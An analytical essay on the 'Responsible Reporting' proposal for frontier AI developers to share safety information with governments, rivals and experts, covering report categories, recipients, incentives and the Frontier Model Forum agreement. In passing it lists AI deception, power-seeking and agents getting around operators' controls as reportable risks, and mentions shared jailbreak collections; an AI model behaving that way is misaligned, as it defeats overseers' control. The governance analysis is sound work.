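# "Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development": a proposal for sharing safety information between AI developers and governments

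## What problem does the proposal address, and what does it propose?

Responsible reporting is a proposed framework for sharing safety information about frontier models, the highly capable general-purpose AI models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers (the organisations that train or release such models) would report what they know about a model's dangers and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, released as a preprint in April 2024 and published that October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

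The paper has ten authors. Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield listed the University of Toronto as their institution, and Hadfield also listed the Vector Institute for AI. Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Asher Brass at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jonas Sandbrink at Oxford, and Thomas Woodside at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Joslyn Barnhart and Mikel Rodriguez worked at Google DeepMind, where Kolt also did his work on the paper. These three probably had a realistic idea of what a developer knows and could share. But Google DeepMind would itself be doing the reporting, which is a reason to examine closely the parts of the design that protect commercial information.

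### The information gap

A developer's staff run the safety tests, see how people use the model, and know which safeguards failed before release. Governments, rival developers and outside researchers see mostly what the company chooses to publish. Yet much of the response to a dangerous model falls to these outsiders, such as a health agency preparing for a biological threat or a competitor whose own model may have the same flaw. Kolt and colleagues add that the capabilities of frontier models are often unpredictable, so the risks keep changing and information becomes outdated. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulators being caught off guard, since its early drafts did not address foundation models (large models that serve many different purposes).

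The premise that developers know what is going on is not always true. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the signs of an incident are often scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications that run on a model. They cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers faults in running services generally, not dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that a developer can be late to learn of trouble with its own product. Developers can report only what they have noticed.

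### Reporting as it stood in spring 2024

When the preprint appeared, the best-known public record of AI failures was the AI Incident Database, a community-run catalogue launched in November 2020. Kolt and colleagues said it contained more than 2,000 reports of AI harms. They objected that it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

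This description is partly wrong. The 2,000 reports were mostly press articles, and several often covered the same event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam counted a little over 300 incidents in those reports. Their definition of an incident already included "near harm", and they proposed a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. One early classification on the AI Incident Database site lists 15 near misses, 41 cases of actual harm and 44 unclear cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the collection had grown to over 750 incidents by September 2024.

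A narrower version of the complaint still holds. The database's editors can record only what somebody has made public, so a worrying result in a developer's internal tests will not reach the database unless someone publishes it. The editors' current rules, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), also usually exclude from "near harm" an event that a system's own safeguard stopped. An attempted misuse that the developer's filters blocked will therefore usually not count as an incident, even if it is made public. Responsible reporting is meant to catch both kinds of event.

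In July 2023, seven AI companies also signed eight voluntary commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. Some developers separately promised the UK government early or priority access to models for safety research. The White House set up no mechanism to check whether companies kept the commitments they made to it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. They could credit only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, because agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.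 The companies had never promised to publicise such sharing, so others may have done it too.

Legal duties were just arriving. The EU's AI Act placed reporting obligations on the providers of high-risk AI systems. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 reached frontier models directly. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", on these matters:

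- training runs under way or planned, and the security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. (Kolt and colleagues write "genetic sequence data"; the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) has the broader "biological sequence data".)

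Kolt and colleagues noticed that the order left open what a report had to contain and what form it should take, and they hoped their framework would help fill in such details. A year into the order, the Department of Commerce stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), ending, after less than fifteen months, the federal requirement that the paper treats as a basis to build on.

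### The framework in brief

Developers would document and report safety-critical information, meaning whatever a recipient needs to know about a model's development, risks, harms or safeguards to decide how to respond. Governments could receive all of it. Other developers would receive the parts about risks and safeguards, without commercially sensitive details of how rivals build their models, and only if they also contributed reports. Independent domain experts from academia and civil society would see roughly what other developers see and would advise both developers and governments. The scheme could be based on voluntary pledges or on law. In the legal version, safe harbours would protect companies from liability arising from their participation.

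Kolt and colleagues present no data or formal model, so their case for the framework rests on comparisons with other industries and on whether reports would plausibly have the effects they expect.

### Three goals, and how a report is supposed to reach them

**Risk awareness.** When a developer reports a failure and the safeguard that did not prevent it, people who did not know such a failure could occur can look for it. Frequent reporting also makes it normal to admit mistakes. The weak point is that someone inside the company must first recognise an event as worth reporting. As of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), whose own definition includes near misses. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although mature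 high-risk industries use such monitoring to detect problems.

**Industry practice.** Reports could change what other developers do by informing them or putting pressure on them. Suppose one company finds that its new model can discover and exploit software flaws without help. Other developers that hear of it can test their current models for the same ability, tighten their safeguards and revise the internal policies that tie precautions to capability levels. Kolt and colleagues say shared reports could also improve emergency plans, internal audits and customer screening. All this seems plausible as long as the companies' models are similar enough that an unexpected finding in one is relevant to the others.

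The argument about pressure is weaker. "Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development" says that a developer that must report its test results will be less inclined to rush at the expense of safety, and that outside scrutiny will push less careful companies to invest more in it. But customers, investors and the general public would not receive the reports. Rivals might think less of a company with poor results, and experts might advise against its practices, but neither group has much power over it. Most of the pressure would have to come from governments, so this goal depends on the next one.

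**Regulatory visibility.** Policymakers need to see how developers build and use a technology to set sensible objectives for regulating it. With timely reports, an agency could write standards that fit the direction of development and perhaps address a risk before it causes harm. A diagram in the published version of the paper shows how a government would respond to a report. Officials would consult the government's own specialists in fields such as national security or public health, and ask the developer for more detail, such as the reasons for its design decisions. They would request further safety evaluations or run their own, perhaps with independent auditors. Finally, they might recommend changes to regulatory standards, such as a new compute threshold.

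### From knowing to acting

Every step in that diagram either gathers more information or ends in a recommendation, and none delays, restricts or withdraws a model. Elsewhere, the paper says national security experts "could propose" additional "governance measures", but it does not specify which measures, or under what authority anyone would impose them. This looks like the weakest part of the argument.

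Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have information security, technical competence, governance capacity (which includes legal authority as well as resources) and independence. They call the combination a new "muscle" that governments will need to grow. An agency needs all four at once, because expert staff cannot act on what they learn without legal authority, and officials with little expertise will struggle to tell which reports matter. Kolt and colleagues list weak institutional capacity among the obstacles to their plan. They propose giving agencies more resources, but only in the version of the framework that rests on regulation. None of the mechanisms they propose for the voluntary version addresses the problem.

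American policy since then illustrates the gap. The reporting section of Executive Order 14110 required companies to hand over information but did not set out what the Commerce Department should do about an alarming result. A June 2026 order from President Trump again seeks early access to frontier models, but through a voluntary framework. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that order authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes an expansion of voluntary oversight that does not include licensing. An official who learned something alarming through this early access would have to persuade the developer to act or find the necessary power in another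 law.

Visibility is still useful, though many of the hoped-for benefits would come slowly. Legislators who know which risks are real can write better rules, and an agency can use what it has learned to argue for the budget and powers it lacks. A government that already has the powers still needs to know when to use them. To that extent, the claim that reporting is necessary for a good response seems sound, but the paper gives much less reason to think that a response will follow.

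### Aviation, finance and healthcare

Kolt and colleagues have no data of their own, so they draw a good deal of support from industries with long-standing reporting practices. Aviation is the strongest comparison. The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA keep databases of accidents and of lesser events that exposed a weakness before anyone was hurt. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) credits these records with supporting safety protocols and informing regulators' decisions. AI companies can likewise learn from near misses, including one another's, before anyone is hurt. Aviation also offers a model for grading the duty to report. As McGregor and colleagues describe the American rules, operators must always report accidents, while reporting lesser incidents is voluntary unless an authority demands it.

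The institution that makes sense of aviation's incident reports is harder to carry over to AI. Airlines operate aircraft, one set of agencies regulates them, and separate bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate what went wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this separation is essential because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who recommends that the EU's AI rules follow aviation in keeping reports apart from liability and setting up independent investigators. Kolt and colleagues propose something like the first measure with their safe harbours, but have no equivalent of the second. Their experts give advice and their auditors look for misreporting, but no body is permanently responsible for establishing why a model failed. According to *From Incidents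 to Insights* (2025), existing AI incident databases have the same defect and also mix cases from many unrelated industries.

Methods for studying AI models are also less settled than those for aircraft or medicines. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes clinical research as a mature example of independent review where private incentives diverge from public welfare, which supports letting outsiders see a developer's results. But it cautions that AI capabilities change quickly, and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. A report about a faulty aircraft part can stay useful for decades because the aircraft type may fly that long, but if a developer replaces an AI model within months, a report about a flaw in it stays useful only if the successor has the same flaw.

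Finance is a poor guide to incident reporting for AI because the sector has no unified framework for AI incidents; *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) draws on healthcare and aviation for lessons on how to build one. Kolt and colleagues instead use finance, along with aviation, to argue that regulators need deep technical knowledge of what they regulate. They note that financial regulators have privileged access to new products so that they can judge the likely effects on consumers and markets, and that aviation regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. But these regulators have legal power over the firms and can inspect for themselves, while officials under responsible reporting would depend largely on what developers tell them, though they could ask for more.

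## What would developers report, and to whom?

Kolt and colleagues sort safety-critical information into three categories, and an item's category determines who receives it.

| Category | What developers would report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of current models; current and planned training runs, including architecture, computing power, data and training objectives; current and expected uses | Governments only |
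| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Governments, participating developers and independent domain experts |
| Mitigations | Alignment techniques, safeguards against misuse and monitoring; security standards, screening of staff and customers, audits | Governments, participating developers and independent domain experts |

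Participating developers and the experts would see reports on incidents, dangerous capabilities, and mitigations. Reportable incidents include deaths, serious injuries, environmental harm, and damage to critical infrastructure. Dangerous capabilities include deception, cyberattacks, weapons development, and signs of long-term planning or power-seeking. When reporting mitigations, a developer would also describe internal procedures that did not work or that it never adopted, which is probably the most awkward information to share with a competitor.

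Kolt and colleagues describe near misses only as harms that did not materialise, which could cover a huge number of events. A later definition is easier to apply. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote with two security agencies, limits the term to events that posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. But it defines an incident as AI agents taking significant actions nobody told them to take and getting around their operator's controls, so a user's failed attempt to get help with malware would not count as a near miss.

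Most of the paperwork would be familiar to developers. For development information, Kolt and colleagues suggest model cards, which are standardised descriptions of a model and its intended uses, including for models still in development. For risks, developers would send test results with the underlying code and data, and records of every safety incident, its causes and the response. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were already reporting some of this in 2024.

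### An example: a software flaw found in testing

Two appendices to the paper list specific items for cybersecurity and biosecurity. For a cybersecurity example, suppose an unreleased model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used file-transfer program while its developer is testing it.

Governments alone would receive the background on the model:

- the training datasets, and how the developer cleaned or anonymised them;
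- the training hardware, the cloud providers and the physical locations of the data centres;
- the software components used in training, any known flaws in them, and the developer's fixes or its reasons for using them anyway;
- whether the developer intends the model for offensive or defensive cyber work, or for developing software or cryptography.

Governments, participating developers and experts would all receive the following:

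- the results of the test and of other evaluations of the model's cyber capabilities;
- a description of the incident, since the appendix counts the discovery of a new flaw as one;
- any evidence of related abilities, such as turning a flaw into a working attack;
- the developer's security standards and access controls, and a technical description of how users can interact with the model.

With this information, another developer could check whether its own model has the same ability. A government could also compare the finding with the model's training data and intended uses.

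The recipients do not include the company that maintains the file-transfer program, which is the one that can repair it. The developer would presumably contact the company anyway, or an official might, but the framework has no step for this. NIST's guidance lists three reporting steps: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. NIST wrote them for agents that exceed their instructions, but coordinating with affected parties would fill the gap here too.

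### Where the categories overlap

If the developer also uses the file-transfer program to train its models, the flaw belongs both on the government-only list of known vulnerabilities and in the incident description that everyone receives. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories are likely to have "significant overlap", and they do not propose a precise boundary. Their example is alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. They regard an advanced technique as both a model capability and a protection against risk, so they are unsure whether anyone outside government should learn about it.

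The problem is clearest with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Because this is an alignment technique, developers would give all recipients a "detailed explanation" of it. But the human feedback and the reward functions are on the government-only list, and Kolt and colleagues say that nobody can get meaningful insight into such a model without granular information about the feedback and reward functions. Independent experts might therefore learn that a developer uses the method without being able to judge how well it works. Kolt and colleagues also argue more generally that policymakers and domain experts cannot assess a model's risks for themselves without information about its development, which fits badly with a rule that keeps such information from independent experts.

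In the biosecurity appendix, it can be unclear who should receive a test result. Evaluations of "biological science capabilities", such as designing experiments or genetic sequences, would go only to governments. All recipients would get the results of "biorisk capability evaluations", which cover how much a model adds to existing non-AI methods and whether it could help someone obtain, make or modify a dangerous pathogen. A single test of experimental design could produce both kinds of result. Training data raises the same problem. Only governments would get the full list of biological data, but developers would tell all recipients whether it included papers on dual-use biology (research with both beneficial and harmful applications).

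Without a definition, the developer initially decides where an item belongs. A company that wanted to keep an embarrassing result from its competitors could call it development information. Governments would still receive the result and might object, but other developers would not know anything was missing.

### Commercial secrecy and danger

Oddly, under the biosecurity lists, developers would tell only governments if a model is good at ordinary laboratory science, but would also tell rival companies and outside academics if it can help someone make a pathogen.

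So the division depends more on commercial secrecy than on danger, and Kolt and colleagues are fairly open about this. They present differential disclosure, which gives different recipients different parts of the same information, mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. In their example, an incident report describes the hazardous use but leaves out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

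It makes sense to share warnings more widely than training details, because a developer with a similar model needs to know what to test for. The government-only list also keeps some dangerous information from spreading more widely, including unfixed flaws in the developer's own software and methods of optimising a model for particular biological tasks.

Besides warnings, the shared lists for biosecurity include details of the fine-tuning (additional training) and scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do) that testers used in their evaluations. Someone with access to another capable model might use those details to bring out the same abilities. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information reaches someone who can misuse it. Kolt and colleagues include information hazards among the obstacles to their plan, and worry that malicious outsiders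 could intercept reports or that recipients could misuse them.

Two leading developers took a more cautious approach than the appendix proposes. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They did not mention telling any other developer or outside expert before the announcement. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, all participating developers and experts would receive evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems.

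It seems right to keep the methods secret, but less so to hide the fact that models can now do this. Other developers need to know that fact so they can test their own models and add safeguards, and they can do both without knowing how to carry out the attack. Disclosing even that much may encourage attackers to start looking. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently accepted that risk, since they told the public that the weaknesses exist and urged a faster move to newer cryptographic standards.

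Dividing such findings by level of detail would probably be better than dividing them by topic. Everyone in the scheme could learn that a capability exists and how serious it is, while very few people would receive the details needed to reproduce it. Differential disclosure is flexible enough to allow this, but the lists in the appendices do not make this distinction.

### The protections in the paper

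Kolt and colleagues propose two main ways to manage information hazards. First, recipients must be able to protect the information they receive, and developers should send reports with the same high-level precautions that experts recommend for developers' internal work. Second, developers could share different information with different government agencies. A developer might tell only some agencies about a dangerous dual-use capability, and specialised cybersecurity or biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields.

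Both answers leave a gap when the recipients are other developers. Government bodies and experts need strong information security to qualify, but the only stated condition for a developer is that it contributes information. Kolt and colleagues suggest that all developers of frontier models could take part, including academic and civil-society groups and organisations in different countries. Some of them may have weak security. Combined with selective disclosure inside government, this could mean that a developer withholds a biological finding from one federal department while sending it to a foreign competitor. Requiring participating developers to meet a minimum security standard would be an easy fix.

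### Who would qualify as a recipient

The four qualities that Kolt and colleagues require of a government recipient have specific meanings:

- **Information security:** it can protect highly sensitive information and prevent its spread or misuse.
- **Technical competence:** it can understand and analyse reports, and has expertise in the relevant fields.
- **Governance capacity:** it has the resources and legal authority to design and carry out a policy response.
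- **Independence:** it has the incentives and motivation to carry out that response systematically and impartially.

Independent experts also need highly effective information security. They should have significant expertise in a field relevant to the risks, especially one where the government lacks expertise, and a "security mindset", meaning the ability and inclination to spot weaknesses and ways to exploit them. The paper does not list independence as a requirement, so a biologist who earned most of their income from one developer could meet every stated requirement. It also does not specify who would choose the experts, although they would advise governments on what developers should report.

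### The US AI Safety Institute as a test case

For the United States, the first recipient Kolt and colleagues name is the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. The institute seemed a natural choice because NIST had technical staff and had already published a framework for managing AI risks. They also name the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Federal Trade Commission.

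In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would still evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in government, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

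The institute was renamed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change looks cosmetic, since the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025.

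The institute's strongest qualification is its technical competence. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also provide for evaluations before release.

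The US center for AI safety has small resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

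The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because NIST lists the October guidance on incidents, a draft on evaluation methods, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in mid-August 2026. The same story also reported a narrower complaint from Congress, which began asking in August why the institute had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

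Information security is difficult to judge from outside. The institute leads unclassified evaluations, so an agency experienced in classified work may be a better recipient for the most dangerous findings. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI told the public to follow the National Security Agency's steps, which fits the suggestion that specialised agencies should receive some reports directly.

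The institute falls short on **governance capacity**. It works through voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards, and none of its listed tasks includes ordering a developer to do anything. The companies' cooperation was also voluntary under President Biden, so the renamings did not cause this weakness.

**Independence** has become the most contested of the four. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials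 told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither shows that anyone altered a finding. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise the institute's decisions, or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

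Both sides may be right, in which case the four criteria conflict. Closeness to the White House could give the institute some of the influence it lacks while making it less impartial. Kolt and colleagues do not discuss this trade-off, though they considered a White House office a suitable recipient. The informality of the reported arrangement seems more worrying than its closeness to the White House. A developer deciding whether to send a sensitive report needs to know who will read it and who can overrule the staff, and an informal reporting line makes both harder to find out.

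### When would a developer have to report?

Kolt and colleagues do not settle when developers should report. A developer could report a fixed number of days or weeks before or after release, or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk, though they note that such a threshold may be harder to define. They also ask whether governments should receive reports on a different schedule than developers and experts do.

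A deadline tied to the model's release would work badly for the flaw in the file-transfer program. The developer could wait months to report it, and might not have to report it at all if it never released the model. Meanwhile, the flaw would remain on users' computers, where somebody else could find it. The cryptographic weaknesses were also found using unreleased models.

A reporting duty that begins with the discovery would avoid this, but it needs a rule about severity, because a capable model might find many minor flaws in one test, and separate reports on each could make the serious one easy to miss. Other items, such as upcoming training runs, are better reported on a fixed schedule, since governments are supposed to hear about them before there is any model to test.

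The best order in which to inform recipients may also depend on the subject. With a software flaw, the developer could tell the government and the program's maintainer immediately, then send full details to other developers once users have installed a fix and the information is much less dangerous. A biological finding may stay dangerous for years because it has no equivalent of a quick software update.

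The US government may have settled some of these questions for its own testing, but outsiders cannot check. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

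## Why would a developer report, and what would hold it back?

A developer that reports a dangerous flaw pays for the work and takes the legal and commercial risks, while much of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Kolt and colleagues list four things that could deter it: competitors might learn its trade secrets, its reputation might suffer, the report might expose it to lawsuits, and its rivals might refuse to take the same risks. They propose a remedy for each, though one is available only if the scheme rests on law.

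### The four deterrents and their remedies

Differential disclosure is the main protection for trade secrets, but it cannot hide everything of value. If a company reports that its unreleased model can find unknown software flaws, rivals learn roughly how advanced the model is, even if they learn nothing about its architecture or training data.

Developers could protect their reputations by removing their names from damaging reports before other developers and experts see them. Governments that meet the framework's criteria would still receive the named versions. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may be able to guess the source from the evaluations in a report. That would probably happen often, since so few companies build frontier models. Anonymity also weakens outside scrutiny, because experts cannot put pressure on an unidentified company.

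"Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development" addresses the risk of lawsuits by proposing a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", for which environmental and financial regulation offer models. But the phrase could be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose a developer reports that a safeguard against cyberattacks is failing and takes months to repair it, during which a hospital suffers an attack that the safeguard should have stopped. A narrow safe harbour would protect the developer only from claims about the report itself, such as a business partner's complaint that it revealed confidential information. A broad one might prevent the hospital from suing at all, which would encourage reporting but remove a reason to fix the flaw. It would probably be better to let the hospital sue, but without using the report as evidence.

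Companies in a voluntary scheme can promise one another confidentiality, but their contracts would not stop a hospital from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours only for the regulatory version, so the voluntary version does little to address the fear of lawsuits.

Kolt and colleagues suggest two answers to the fear that rivals will stay out. The first is reciprocity: developers that contribute no reports receive none. The second is for companies to commit jointly in advance, which they could back with a refundable bond. Each company would pay the bond before joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues do not specify how large the bond should be, who would hold it, or who would judge good faith.

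A company that joins may still send inaccurate or incomplete reports. In the regulatory version, the law could penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by the regulator could help detect it. Other developers may lack the staff to collect and document so much information. Government agencies could help, if they had the resources.

### A reason not to test

Kolt and colleagues also point out that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A company that doesn't run a test has no result to report. Penalties for misreporting could make this worse, because they would apply to a company that conceals a test result but not to one that avoids testing. A safe harbour would only partly help, because a bad result could still delay a release or attract a regulator's attention.

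The economics of voluntary disclosure suggests that if customers know every seller has a test result, they will assume the worst about any seller that doesn't publish. Sellers with good results therefore publish them, then those with average results do so to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and eventually almost everyone publishes. This breaks down when outsiders cannot tell whether a seller has tested, because a silent seller might simply have nothing to disclose. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has tested a frontier model, so the pressure to disclose may be weak.

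The most direct way to keep developers from skipping tests would be to require certain tests as well as the reporting of their results. Kolt and colleagues do not propose this. A lighter rule would at least reveal skipped tests by making each developer list the tests it has run and the standard ones it has skipped, even if the results stayed confidential.

### Reciprocity in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a developer loses 5 units of value by contributing reports, through staff time and commercial risk, and gains 2 units from the reports of each of the other members.

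Without reciprocity, a developer receives the others' reports whether or not it contributes, so contributing only leaves it 5 worse off. Yet if six developers all contributed, each would receive reports worth 10 and be 5 better off than if none did.

With reciprocity, a developer has to contribute to receive anything, so the number of other members decides whether joining is worthwhile:

| Other members | Value of their reports | Gain or loss from joining |
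|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 |
| 5 | 10 | +5 |

A developer gains from joining only if at least three others join. Among six developers, full participation and no participation are both stable, because a developer that left the full group would give up a gain of 5, and one that joined alone would lose 5. Reciprocity makes full participation possible, but each developer must believe that enough others will join, and a joint commitment could create that belief.

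Suppose each company has posted a bond of 2, and departures have left one company with only two partners. It would lose 1 by staying but 2 by leaving, so it stays. The three remaining members can then look for a fourth, whose arrival would make membership worthwhile again. With only one partner, the company would still leave, because it would lose 3 by staying. The bond also becomes less effective as it is paid back. Once half has been returned, a company with two partners would lose 1 whether it stayed or left. A bond larger than 5 would keep even a lone member from leaving, but companies would be more reluctant to pay it.

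Reciprocity cannot ensure that the reports are useful. Suppose an accurate but uninformative report costs 1 and earns the same access as a full one. A company with five partners then gains 9 instead of 5 by sending the thin report. If all six companies do this and thin reports are worthless to the others, each loses 1. Confiscating the bond of 2 would not deter thin reports even if every one were caught, because sending one saves 4. Expulsion would deter them, but someone would have to decide how much detail is enough. Penalties for misreporting help only if the law also sets a minimum standard, because otherwise a thin report can be accurate and omit nothing required.

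The example also leaves out competition. A company that shares security information gives its rivals some help, which can reduce its own advantage. If a contributor loses 1 for each recipient that uses its report, each partner adds a net 1 instead of 2, and a company gains from joining only if at least six others take part. But a serious accident at one company can bring public distrust and stricter rules for the whole industry, so each company has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid one.

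Reciprocity also creates a safety risk. A small developer that finds reporting too expensive would receive no warnings, although its model might have the same flaw that members are discussing. It would make sense to send urgent warnings to all developers and reserve more detailed material for those that report.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Some frontier developers already share information of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that began work in July 2023. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), testified at a subcommittee hearing in June 2026. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the member companies had signed a voluntary agreement. It covers three kinds of information:

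- vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security, including designing evaluations, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. A company that learns of a rival model's hacking ability may therefore test its own models for that ability, but presumably may not use the information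 to build a better hacking model. Kolt and colleagues limit who receives each kind of information but not how recipients may use it. Even a report without technical details can help a competitor, and limits on use would partly address that problem.

The Frontier Model Forum also had to deal with antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from exchanging certain information. Kolt and colleagues do not include antitrust law in their list of deterrents. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope of the agreement and the necessary legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* described the result as a secure and confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The Forum's public accounts do not explain how these protections work in practice.

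By then, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Frontier Model Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

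None of these accounts states how many reports the members exchanged, how many each company contributed, or how quickly warnings arrived. They do not describe a specific flaw that one company fixed because of another's report, or mention a minimum contribution. An outsider would therefore find it hard to tell whether the six companies were sharing generously or sending thin reports. It is reasonable to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category without helping an attacker.

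Still, the agreement is some evidence that the fear that rivals will stay out is a smaller obstacle than it seems in theory. Six competitors signed without a safe harbour, and the Forum's accounts mention no bond. It probably helped that they already belonged to the same organisation and agreed to share only a narrow range of information.

Their agreement also covers much less than Kolt and colleagues propose. It does not include governments or independent experts, so it cannot make regulators better informed or subject the companies to outside scrutiny. It does not cover reports on planned training runs. As of May 2026, the Forum was working to bring in other frontier companies and exploring how to share information with governments. Its members did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, some of whose models could well have the same weaknesses.

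### Does sharing have to lead to a reporting duty?

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold. It warns against designing a sharing scheme in which taking part accidentally triggers reporting duties, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share".

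This is a problem for responsible reporting, which sends much the same information to competitors and governments. In a regulatory version, a company could not warn its rivals about a flaw without also informing the authorities. The Forum has a stake in the matter, since its members would have to fulfil any such duties, but it is right that a company that can choose whether to share will share less if doing so involves a regulator.

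Lawmakers could largely avoid this by requiring a developer to report a serious incident whether or not it had told its competitors. Telling them would then create no new duty, though it might create evidence, such as a message showing that the company knew about the incident earlier than it had claimed. A rule could limit how regulators use messages from the sharing scheme while still requiring the company to report the incident.

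### Threats and legal protection in the United States

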